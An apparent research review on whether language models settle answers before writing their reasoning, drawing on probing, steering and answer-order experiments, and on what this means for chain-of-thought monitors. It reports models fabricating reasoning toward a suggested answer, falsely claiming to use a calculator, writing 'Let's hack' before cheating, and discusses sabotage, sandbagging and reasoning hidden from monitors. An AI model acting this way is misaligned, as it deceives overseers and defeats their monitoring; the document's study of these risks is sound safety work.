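Unlike the methods so far, a masked diffusion model doesn't have to write from left to right. It starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once, using the text on both sides of each blank. It then keeps the predictions it is most confident about, blanks out the rest, and repeats until the text is complete. If a question requires the answer before the reasoning, the model can still fill in the answer last. This removes the need for hidden lookahead on that answer, but doesn't make the model better at it.

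*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) compared models on problems where the prompt asked for either the reasoning or the answer first. Putting the answer first reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, by up to 67 per cent. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, lost at most 14 per cent. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from the parameters of an autoregressive model, lost up to 46 per cent. Being able to generate tokens in a flexible order is therefore not enough to prevent a large loss if the model has learned to depend on the usual order.

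LLaDA has an advantage over Qwen only when the answer has to come before the reasoning. In that order, LLaDA solved about 55 per cent of school mathematics problems and Qwen solved 23 per cent. With the reasoning first, LLaDA's score was only slightly higher, but the size of Qwen's drop between the two orders implies that it scored roughly 70 per cent or more.

Yu and colleagues tested when the diffusion model LLaDA commits to an answer by hiding several numbers in a distracting text and asking for the result of a formula. LLaDA had filled in the answer to X + Y + Z by about step 10 of 256, but took until about step 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. When they forced it to write from left to right, it committed to both answers between steps 10 and 14. Decoding by confidence therefore postpones difficult answers, but that isn't always enough, since the model got only one answer to the hardest formula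 right. The benefit also weakens when the working is about as hard as the answer, because the model's confidence then doesn't clearly favor filling in the working first.

Flexible order can help a great deal with planning puzzles. *Thinking into the Future* cites large gains for diffusion models on Sudoku, and such models have also learned star graphs that an autoregressive model could not. In Sudoku, the easy cells determine the hard ones, and there is only one right answer.

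*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) finds that the same freedom can be a disadvantage in other reasoning problems. The study ran diffusion models in free order and in left-to-right order, and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Free order was competitive and often better with a single attempt, but left-to-right order improved faster with more attempts and also solved most of the problems that free order could solve. A possible explanation is that the positions where a model is least confident are often those where it chooses between approaches. If it fills in the easier text around such a position first, that text may settle the choice, and repeated attempts will then resemble each other.

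### Training on the model's own output

Hanna and Ameisen raise the possibility that reinforcement learning increases the pressure to plan. Under teacher forcing, a poor early choice does little harm beyond that token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response and receives a reward for the result. If it begins a line of verse in a way that can't lead to a rhyme, it has to continue from there, and the low reward counts against the early words too.

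This is plausible, but there seems to be no direct test of it. Instruction training did not make the Qwen-3 models better at choosing "an", but that comparison did not isolate reinforcement learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a theory of how learning rules affect the plans a model outputs. In that theory, Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, can preserve a variety of correct plans better than the more common policy-gradient method. The paper does not examine whether a model forms a plan in its hidden states before writing.

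The effect could go the other way in models that reason before they answer. A model that can earn the same reward by writing out a plan has less need to form one internally. Researchers could test this by taking one model before and after reinforcement learning, changing its hidden states at the line break of a couplet, and comparing how often the rhyme and the words leading up to it change.

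## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

A model that writes out its reasoning has less need to compute the answer in its hidden states, but it may do so anyway. In that case, it already has an answer before it writes the reasoning, and the reasoning only leads up to that answer.

When a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have helped produce the answer, because the answer depends only on the tokens before it. The explanation may still be accurate, since the model could have used the same reasons in its hidden states, but it could also be a justification for an answer the model can no longer change. When the reasoning comes first, it can influence the answer, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

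Writing the answer before the reasoning is equivalent in principle to writing it after, just as two primes can be listed before or after their product. But a model that answers first has to get from the question to the start of the answer in a single forward pass. Its accuracy when it answers first roughly measures how often it could have the right answer before it reasons.

### Accuracy in the two orders

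In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning on 25 tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of these tasks.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, answer only | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | Qwen 2.5 7B, answer only | Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning first |
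|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 9 | 85 | 20 | 90 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 0 | 66 | 2 | 89 |
| Ordering five objects from clues | 37 | 51 | 54 | 65 |
| Plausibility of sentences about sport | 74 | 79 | 70 | 75 |
| Film recommendations | 63 | 53 | 66 | 60 |
| Average of all 25 tasks | 46 | 69 | 52 | 77 |

The models gave these immediate answers without any explanation, but adding one afterwards should make little difference. When Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer school mathematics questions first and then explain its answers, it scored close to the 20 per cent here.

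Reasoning helps most in arithmetic, where each step depends on the result of the previous one. It adds little to judgements about sport and makes film recommendations worse.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, made the same comparison on two reasoning tasks. In DecisionDepth, a synthetic task, the model applies a series of rules to pick one of several candidates. Llama-3.1-8B got 17.8 per cent of these items right when it answered directly, no better than guessing, and 51.1 per cent when it reasoned first. On logic puzzles about the order of five or seven objects, Qwen3.5-4B got 58 per cent right when it answered directly and 85 per cent when it reasoned first. Guessing would give about 17 per cent, so the model could solve many of these puzzles without writing out its reasoning.

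### When deciding first works better

Putting the answer first works better for some tasks. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose actions from camera images. The tasks included deciding which way to drive, for example to leave a car park, and controlling a simulated robot arm. The researchers compared models trained to output only an action, to reason and then act, or to act and then explain.

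| Output format | Driving decisions (F1 score, %) | Robot tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | 73.5 | 62.0 |
| Reasoning, then action | 72.1 | 67.1 |
| Action, then explanation | 74.5 | 69.2 |

The models that explained their actions afterwards did better than those that never explained them, although each explanation came too late to influence the action it explained. Lin and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped during training, when learning to predict them improved the hidden states that the model also uses to choose actions.

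These models differ in their training as well as their output order, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of order. Another driving model, trained on an equal mixture of the two formats that include reasoning, gives a cleaner comparison. It scored 71.7 when it reasoned first and 74.0 when it decided first. The researchers also tested two existing models on three sets of questions about videos, changing only the order requested in the prompt. Both models did better with the answer first on all three sets, by about 1 to 4 percentage points.

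The driving decisions may not need many steps. In one example, a sign shows that the exit is to the right, and the correct decision is to turn right. A model that can read this from the image gains little by describing the scene first, and the description may contain mistakes. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on shorter, better organised reasoning, its reasoning-first score rose to 73.9, so part of the disadvantage came from the quality of the text. An earlier version of the model, without the extra training on driving, improved from 63.7 to 68.9 when it reasoned first.

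Written reasoning can determine a model's decision even when it doesn't improve it. Lin and colleagues took a driving model that reasons before deciding and replaced its reasoning with text that didn't match the scene. Its score fell from 72.1 to 11.8. Changing only words such as "right" and "left" in the model's own text lowered the score to 16.8. However, the reasoning in this data usually ends by stating the decision, so the model may have mostly copied the last line. The experiment shows that the model follows what it has written, but not that it needed the text to decide, since models that decided first did slightly better with the same images.

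### Answers readable from the prompt

If a model has an answer before it starts to reason, a probe may be able to detect it in the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Dong and colleagues tested this in their experiments on "response planning". They asked models to explain their thinking in one short sentence and then choose one of five options. Probes on the prompt activations predicted the eventual choice well above chance, even when trained on one set of questions and tested on another.

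The same study shows why such a prediction may not reflect a plan. The probes could also predict whether the model would answer a difficult medical question correctly. A model presumably doesn't plan to get a question wrong, so the probes more likely detect how hard the question is. Similarly, a probe that predicts response length may only detect what kind of question the prompt contains.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to reason about 12 types of problem and used probes to predict how long its reasoning would be. The probes did well on Parity, which asks whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. But the model counts through the sequence one digit at a time, so a longer input leads to longer reasoning. The predictions were much less reliable on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on a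 path between two points that the model has yet to find.

When Dong and colleagues also applied their probes throughout the response, accuracy at predicting the animal in a story started high, fell in the middle and rose towards the end. They suggest that the model outlines the response, then concentrates on individual tokens, then returns to the outline. But they had trained the probes on hidden states from the prompt, so the dip may only mean that the model represents the same information differently while it writes. They leave open whether the model uses any of this information.

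In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a model's answer can be read from its hidden states and whether changing those states changes the answer. They asked five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question. They placed a probe at the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the reasoning begins. They measured the probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a question the model will answer "yes" than to one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

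| Question | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with reasoning (%) | AUC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the clues? | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The more the reasoning improves accuracy, the less well the probe can predict the answer before the reasoning is written. On the questions about clues, the probe's AUC was only about 0.7 for three of the other four models.

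The probe probably detected the model's own answer rather than the correct one. Gemma 2 2B got only 77 per cent of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have mispredicted the model's answer whenever the model was wrong.

To find out whether the models needed their reasoning, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most a fifth of the answers changed. They then altered the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. This altered reasoning changed between 52 and 78 per cent of answers on the anachronism questions, where the ellipsis had changed at most 14 per cent. A model can thus have an answer before it writes its reasoning and still change it if the written reasoning supports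 a different one. The driving model may be a similar case, since it followed misleading text even though such models can decide from the image.

### Changing the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the opposite answer, using the direction the probe had found. This changed more answers than pushing the hidden states equally far in a random direction. One model normally judged a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw implausible, but when steered, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion no longer followed from it.

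The invented fact about Messi suggests that a model's inclination towards an answer can shape its reasoning. However, the researchers steered every token the model wrote, including the answer, so some answers may have changed only because the vector favoured the other option at the end. Strong steering also damaged the reasoning. In a sample of 200 changed answers, an AI judge found that 108 combined a false premise with a conclusion that didn't follow, though the judge's labels were only about 80 per cent consistent when it repeated the task.

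The results were also much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its answers were harder to read in advance except on the anachronism questions, and steering changed only slightly more answers than random perturbations did. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models determine most of their answers during the reasoning. Another possible explanation is that this steering method works poorly on them.

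### Following the answer through the reasoning

Xu and colleagues tested when a probe could first read the model's final answer. On Parity, the probe gave the answer a probability near 0.5 (chance) until the model had counted the last digit, when the probability jumped to 0.97. The entire sequence was in the prompt, so the model could have counted ahead, but the probe showed no sign of this even one digit before the end. On Cycle, the probe could read the answer only after the written reasoning had traced a complete path or cycle. Without written reasoning, models did little better than chance on both tasks.

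On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probes often detected a signal for the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues regard this signal as a rough impression rather than the result of a hidden chain of reasoning. They point out that the early probe's predictions were correct less often than the answers the model gave when it had to respond immediately. But a weak probe could also cause this difference, so the gap doesn't show that the model had only a rough impression.

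Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science. At each stage of the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

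- A probe combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which answer, if any, it had reached.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the model reading the text could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text-reading model improved. A value near 0 means that the answer emerged in the hidden states and in the text at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions the two rates were further apart than for DeepSeek-R1.

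In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe was more than 90 per cent confident of the answer before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

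The probe's prediction did change on another MMLU-Redux question, which asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step, the written reasoning addressed the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Cutting off the reasoning at the start would have produced the wrong answer here. The reasoning may therefore still catch occasional mistakes, even when most answers stay the same without it.

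The forced answers matter because they don't depend on what a probe can detect, and a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has no answer yet. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes on a single token performed near chance, and only probes that combined many tokens could read the answer. Han and colleagues' small probe on the prompt likewise failed to find the eventual answer to MMLU questions, scoring 26.6 per cent when guessing would give 25.

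### The final answer or the next name

A probe can also predict the final answer without detecting any decision. Reasoning often mentions several candidates before the conclusion, and just before the model writes a candidate's name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that name. If that candidate is also the final answer, the probe can predict the answer from this information alone.

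To separate these possibilities, Han and colleagues looked at the token just before the model first wrote a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet written the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another of the same design to predict the final answer. All the responses ended in the correct answer, so the two targets always differed. The table gives each probe's accuracy, with chance accuracy in brackets.

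| Model and task | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | .705 (.211) | .166 (.173) |

Guessing is slightly more accurate for the next candidate because the final answer is never one of the options. The logic puzzles are a weaker test because only 61 of them met the original condition, so Han and colleagues also included positions after the model had named the right answer.

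In the first row, the probe revealed almost perfectly which candidate the model was about to mention, but hardly anything about its final answer. The probe could identify the final answer only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Its accuracy was 18 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer, 39 per cent four tokens before and 86 per cent one token before, then fell back to 39 per cent two tokens after.

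To check whether the probe was too weak to find the final answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the hidden states. On DecisionDepth with Qwen3.5-4B, a tenth of the full signal raised accuracy from .221 to .317. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this form, but the model might represent its own answer differently.

The result was the opposite in Qwen3-8B, which the researchers tested on MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on. Here the probe combined all the tokens so far, as in Boppana and colleagues' work, and they used every position where the next option letter in the text differed from the final answer. Both letters were readable, but the final answer was much easier to read. At one layer, the probe for the final answer was 63 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common letter, while the probe for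 the next letter was only 23 points more accurate.

Further checks suggest that this probe did more than copy letters from the text. It could predict the final answer before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct one 12 per cent of the time. The next letter and the final answer are still not equally easy to predict, because the next letter keeps changing during a response and the final answer stays the same.

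Han and colleagues can't explain the reversal because the model, task, positions and probe all changed at once. They tried to test two models on both tasks with a single method, but couldn't make the comparison because the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly on DecisionDepth. Their study covers only four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three of them related. The DecisionDepth results apply only to correct responses that mention a wrong candidate first, and the test of Qwen3-8B followed two failed attempts with other models.

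Their interventions didn't show whether the model's answer was already settled. Steering the model towards another candidate at the point where it wrote its answer had no effect in 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from steering. In an exploratory test, they replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70 per cent of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases. It might have kept an answer it already had or worked out the same answer again from the remaining text.

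These findings don't affect all probes equally. Cox and colleagues probe the model before any reasoning, when it isn't about to state its answer, although the first sentence it is about to write could already favour one side. The late jump that Xu and colleagues found on Parity comes when the model is about to give its conclusion, so the jump may show only that the model is ready to write the answer.

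### Working back from a suggested answer

Tracing a model's features can show more directly how an answer shapes the reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The prompt said the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute such a cosine directly, but its written reasoning gave the value as 0.8, which makes the product 4.

The trace showed that the 0.8 came from the user's suggested answer, 4. Features for that 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 / 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

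A reader could not have detected this from the value alone, because 0.8 looks like a reasonable approximation of the true cosine, which is about 0.755 with the angle in radians.

For comparison, the researchers gave Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which it can compute. It worked from the square root of 64 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes wrote that it was unsure. When asked for the difficult cosine without a suggested answer, it claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation.

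The cosine example resembles backward planning because a representation of the result causes the model to write a step that leads to it. But the user supplied the result, so the example doesn't show that Haiku settles on its own answers before it reasons. Lindsey and colleagues also call their examples somewhat artificial and say they had a clear guess about what they would find.

### How early commitment depends on the task

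If a model's answer is settled before it writes its reasoning, skipping the reasoning should reduce accuracy very little. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip it whenever a probe on the first five tokens gave a high enough confidence score. The model skipped the reasoning on 16.2 per cent of commonsense questions, 12.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions, 1.2 per cent of GPQA questions and none of the Parity problems. Its average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

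The evidence for early commitment is strongest for questions that a model can answer by recalling a fact or recognising something odd, such as an anachronism. Probes can detect many of these answers before the reasoning starts, and most stay the same when researchers remove the reasoning. "Commitment" may be too strong a word, because misleading reasoning can change the answer.

On tasks made of dependent steps, such as Parity or multi-step arithmetic, the models tested show little evidence of committing to an answer early. Their immediate answers are often no better than guesses, and on Parity the final answer doesn't become readable until the counting is complete. A model could start with a guess, but its final answer evidently doesn't depend on it.

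Difficult science questions fall in between. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond as soon as a probe's confidence reached 80 per cent, which saved half of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. For many of these questions, the model seems to reach its answer partway through the reasoning and then continue writing. The evidence on driving decisions is only indirect. Models can decide well without reasoning first, but Lin and colleagues didn't test whether a model that reasons first already has a decision in its hidden states.

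A task can also move from one group to another as models improve. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs, and found that a probe could generally read answers to MMLU-Redux questions earlier in the reasoning of larger models. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance. Astra can already answer some questions with four or five dependent steps without writing out any reasoning, so it may settle on answers before it starts writing on problems that the models in these studies could solve only by reasoning in text.

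## What the visible text reveals to a monitor

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or investigate it. If a model determines its answer before it writes its reasoning, the text the monitor reads may have played no part in producing that answer. How much the text reveals therefore depends on how much computation the model can do without writing it out.

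### Why long reasoning has to appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues base their main argument for monitoring on the structure of the transformer. If reasoning takes more dependent steps than fit in one forward pass, the model has to write some intermediate results into the text, which acts as its working memory.

The argument also needs two assumptions. The first is that the most dangerous actions, such as a model secretly copying its own parameters out of a company's computers, require long reasoning. The second is that people can understand what the model writes, which Korbak and colleagues expect by default because models learn to write from human text. If both hold, a model can't plan such an action without leaving readable traces.

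Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of the reasoning will appear in the text. A model could write out the harmless part of its work and do the incriminating part in its hidden states. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) goes further and describes difficult tasks as forcing models to reveal their reasoning. That is too strong, because a motive can be much simpler than the work it affects. A model may need pages of text to design a complicated program but very little reasoning to decide to leave a bug in it.

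Models also write down things they could have left out. Some have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity, and say it is unclear how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far. The difference matters because a propensity can disappear. Rewarding shorter reasoning may train a model to skip revealing steps, and a model with information about the monitor may leave them out. Such statements persist partly because developers usually train reasoning models on their final answers and don't penalise reasoning that looks bad.

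The industry has largely accepted this view of monitoring as useful but fragile. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing standards for measuring monitorability and using them in deployment decisions. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject in their system cards, which describe a new model and its tests.

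In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic makes the more limited claim that if information doesn't appear legibly in the text, the model is probably not reasoning about it at length and has to do any thinking about it within single forward passes. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. In one test, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance didn't suffer, so the model was relying on the meaning of the text and not on a code hidden in the wording. This is good evidence about mathematics but little evidence about subjects that a model might have a reason to conceal.

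The same update reports a small exception in recent Claude models, which do slightly better when given meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3", in place of reasoning. They apparently use the extra positions for computation unrelated to the text there, and they could do the same while writing ordinary reasoning. But because the filler contains no intermediate results, this computation has to run almost entirely in parallel and can't form a long chain of steps.

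### Decisions that come before their reasons

Whether a monitor can see the work behind a decision depends on what the model wrote before stating it. If the model states a decision in its first line, the response may contain no record of how the model reached it, even if pages of reasoning follow.

When a model writes a decision before its reasons, the consequences for a monitor depend on the decision. If the model writes the 4 of 402 without showing the carries, anyone can check the sum. If it gives 25 as the first step of a path, a reader can follow the remaining steps and see whether they reach the target. But if an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, deletes a folder to free up disk space and then explains why, a monitor that needs the explanation will read it too late to prevent the deletion. Verdicts and scores often have no independent answer to compare them with, so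 a reader has to judge them by their reasons.

Asking a model to reason first doesn't always stop it from giving a verdict before its reasons, because it can do this inside a chain of thought too. If the chain of thought opens with "The answer is probably B, but let me check," the model arrived at B before the monitor had anything to read, although the check may still change the answer.

Some harmful decisions may not require written reasoning. In its *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Anthropic considers a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research, for example by writing buggy code or pursuing unpromising ideas. Each act could be simple, and if the context makes both the motive and the method obvious, the model might not reason about it at all, leaving the monitor nothing to detect. Anthropic therefore counts monitoring as only a weak safeguard in this case and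 relies mainly on evidence that the model is unlikely to have harmful goals.

### A review form that asks for the rating first

Suppose a journal has a language model review submitted papers. The form asks for a rating from 1 to 10, followed by a justification. According to the instructions, the reviewer should score originality, method and clarity out of 10, count method twice, and round the average. For one paper, a careful reading would give 8 for originality, 4 for method and 9 for clarity:

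(8 + 2 × 4 + 9) / 4 = 25 / 4 = 6.25, which rounds to 6.

If the model fills in the form without reasoning first, it has to judge all three criteria and combine them before it writes the 6. It might do this in its hidden states, or it might use a shortcut, such as giving a 7 to most papers with a well-written abstract. A monitor can't tell from the justification which it did, because the model writes the justification afterwards and can fit it to the score either way.

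The rating, like the number of reasons in a list, may depend on chance. If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a 6 and 0.3 to a 7, about three runs in ten will produce a 7. In each run the model then justifies the number it has written, perhaps treating the weak method more gently after a 7. A monitor would find both reviews coherent, but could not tell from either one that a random draw had decided the rating.

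Now suppose the journal moves the rating to the end of the form. The model writes evidence and then a score for each criterion, followed by the average score and the rating. Under "method", it writes that the study had 12 participants and no control group, and gives a 4. The average is 6.25, so the model only has to round it to get the rating.

A monitor can now check whether the study really had 12 participants, whether that justifies a method score of 4, and whether the average is correct. If the model gave a rating of 9 after these scores, the mismatch would be obvious. The journal can also test whether the model uses its own text by changing the evidence on method to describe a sound study, raising the score from 4 to 8, and letting the model continue from there. The average would then be (8 + 16 + 9) / 4 = 8.25, so the rating should be 8. If the model still wrote 6, it would evidently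 not be using the written scores. Korbak and colleagues recommend such tests. They can't work when the rating comes first, because there is no earlier reasoning to change.

The evidence also has to come before each individual score. If the form asks for a score on method and then for comments, that score still comes before its reasons, even though the overall rating is at the end.

Even with the best order, the model may have settled on a rating early. If it leaned towards an 8 from the start, it could score the method 7 instead of 4, giving (8 + 14 + 9) / 4 = 7.75, which rounds to 8. The calculation would be correct, and the monitor would notice a problem only if it judged the method for itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it found a value for a cosine by working backwards from a user's suggested answer. Written working can also describe a method the model never used, as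 when Haiku said it had carried the 1.

Changing the text doesn't rule out an early decision either. In earlier experiments, models often followed altered reasoning even on questions where they gave the same answer with or without their original reasoning. So if the rating rises to 8 after the change, the text can influence the rating, but the model may still have settled on a 6 by the time it began the original review. The journal could also ask for an immediate rating in separate runs. If these ratings nearly always matched the ones given after the evidence, writing out the evidence would probably have little effect on the rating. Putting the rating last doesn't always make it more accurate, since some driving models made slightly better decisions when they explained them afterwards.

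The order of the form matters less if the model writes a chain of thought before filling it in, because it can work out the 6 in its reasoning and then copy it into the first box. A monitor with access to the reasoning can tell this apart from an immediate guess, but an editor who sees only the finished form can't.

### How large the gap is

The limits found in star graphs suggest that models can hide only a little planning. Xu and colleagues argue that if hidden reasoning is similarly shallow in other areas, models may have to write out the reasoning that complex tasks require. They emphasise that scale helped little, as GPT-4o got only two steps further than a tiny transformer. They also cite earlier work in which language models struggled to combine several facts without writing out the steps.

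Hanna and Ameisen regard hidden planning as a possible safety risk because a model could use it to scheme without alerting a monitor. But the open Qwen-3 models they tested seldom planned far ahead in couplets, and the smaller ones often failed to prepare even for the next word. Forward planning also developed faster with scale than backward planning. Such a model may therefore represent a later word without being able to arrange much of the text around it, as deceiving a monitor over a long response would presumably require.

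Some of the same evidence suggests that the gap is growing. Both kinds of planning improved with scale, and the largest Qwen-3 model whose features Hanna and Ameisen traced has only 14 billion parameters. Small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles also learned much deeper hidden search. Xu and colleagues note that a deeper search only repeats the same operation more times, so a model that learns the shallow version can build on it. They claim that rewarding the final answer alone is a weak way to teach deeper hidden planning, not that such planning is impossible. A developer could therefore widen the gap unintentionally by training on problems that range from easy to hard.

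New architectures could further widen the gap between a model's visible text and its hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues propose that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. To make this practical, they precisely define opaque serial depth, the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as written text. This depth limits how much hidden sequential work a model can do, but a model may use very little of it, as the failures on star graphs show. A higher limit is still a reason to test a model again, because the model might learn to use the added depth during training.

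The evidence for a small gap therefore mostly shows what certain models happened to learn, and much of it comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. It also concerns the depth of hidden lookahead, which matters for an elaborate plan but very little for a decision to do slightly worse work.

### What models solve without writing

Direct measurements are more useful to a developer than an argument from architecture, and *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If it relies on reading the chain of thought, the developer also has to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

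For its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic measured how well Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 solve mathematics problems without written reasoning, using problems that had not leaked into their training data. Both models solved about half of the problems that take a person around 2.4 minutes. When the prompt repeated each problem five times, they solved about half of those that take a person around 3.3 minutes. Repetition probably helps because every word of a later copy can attend to the complete problem, while the early words of the first copy can't attend to anything after them.

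Opus 4.6 also did well without written reasoning on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Anthropic attributes this to test material leaking into the training data. Without leakage, the result would suggest much stronger hidden reasoning, since most of the problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. A high score without written reasoning is therefore only evidence of hidden reasoning if the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

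From these and other tests, Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is probably too weak at hidden reasoning to repeatedly work out a complex sabotage plan without anyone noticing. A model has to work out the plan again in each conversation unless it writes it down somewhere, because it can't carry a hidden plan from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it, but has removed the figures to protect its intellectual property. It also says that it has not broadly assessed which dangerous tasks models can do without extended reasoning, and that subtle underperformance may not require much reasoning.

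Independent estimates suggest that these abilities have since grown quickly. Redwood Research's figure for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, close to Anthropic's for Opus 4.6, while the rough estimate for Astra was 15 to 40 minutes. That is 5 to 13 times as long, an increase that would have taken two to four years at the earlier rate of one doubling a year. The comparison is loose because Astra had nearly saturated many of the tests and Anthropic used only mathematics. But even the low end of the Astra estimate is far above the level on which Anthropic based its argument about Opus 4.6.

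Anthropic's report lists developments that would stop its argument from applying to a future model, including a new mechanism that allows dramatically more reasoning outside readable text. Whether Astra's looped layers are such a mechanism is debatable, since they don't let hidden reasoning continue from token to token without limit. Either way, a developer would need new measurements before making the same argument about a model like Astra.

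None of these times translates directly into minutes of hidden scheming. A mathematics problem states everything the model needs and has one correct answer, whereas a model planning sabotage would have to notice an opportunity, judge the risk of detection and choose an action. It might be better or worse at this than at mathematics. Korbak and colleagues recommend testing hidden reasoning on a variety of tasks, including agentic ones, which would be closer to sabotage than mathematics is.

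### Adding a view of the hidden states

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), defines misalignment as a property of a model's computation that need not be observable. Scheming within a single forward pass counts, even if the output looks harmless. A monitor that reads only text can't detect such misalignment, so it would need to be combined with tools that examine the hidden states. The table shows what the main tools could contribute in the review form example.

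| Tool | What it could add | Cost | Known false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | An estimate of the rating before the model writes any evidence | Low, once there are enough labelled examples | Finds information that the model doesn't use; learns quirks of its training examples |
| Activation patching | A test of whether an early state affects the final rating | Many repeated runs on matched pairs of papers | Misses information held in several places; a crude change can damage the output |
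| Transcoder | A trace of the concepts that led to the rating | Very high if none exists for the model | Leaves part of the computation unexplained; depends on people's labels for features |

A probe is the only one of these tools that could easily run on every review. Ma and Rui trained theirs on 1,000 couplets, and applying a linear probe takes far less computation than running the model. If it predicted a 6 with high confidence before the model had written any evidence, the journal would have reason to examine that review more closely. But the probe might only have learned that papers with small samples tend to get a 6, without detecting any decision the model has made. It could also be reading a state that the model never uses, as happened with the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

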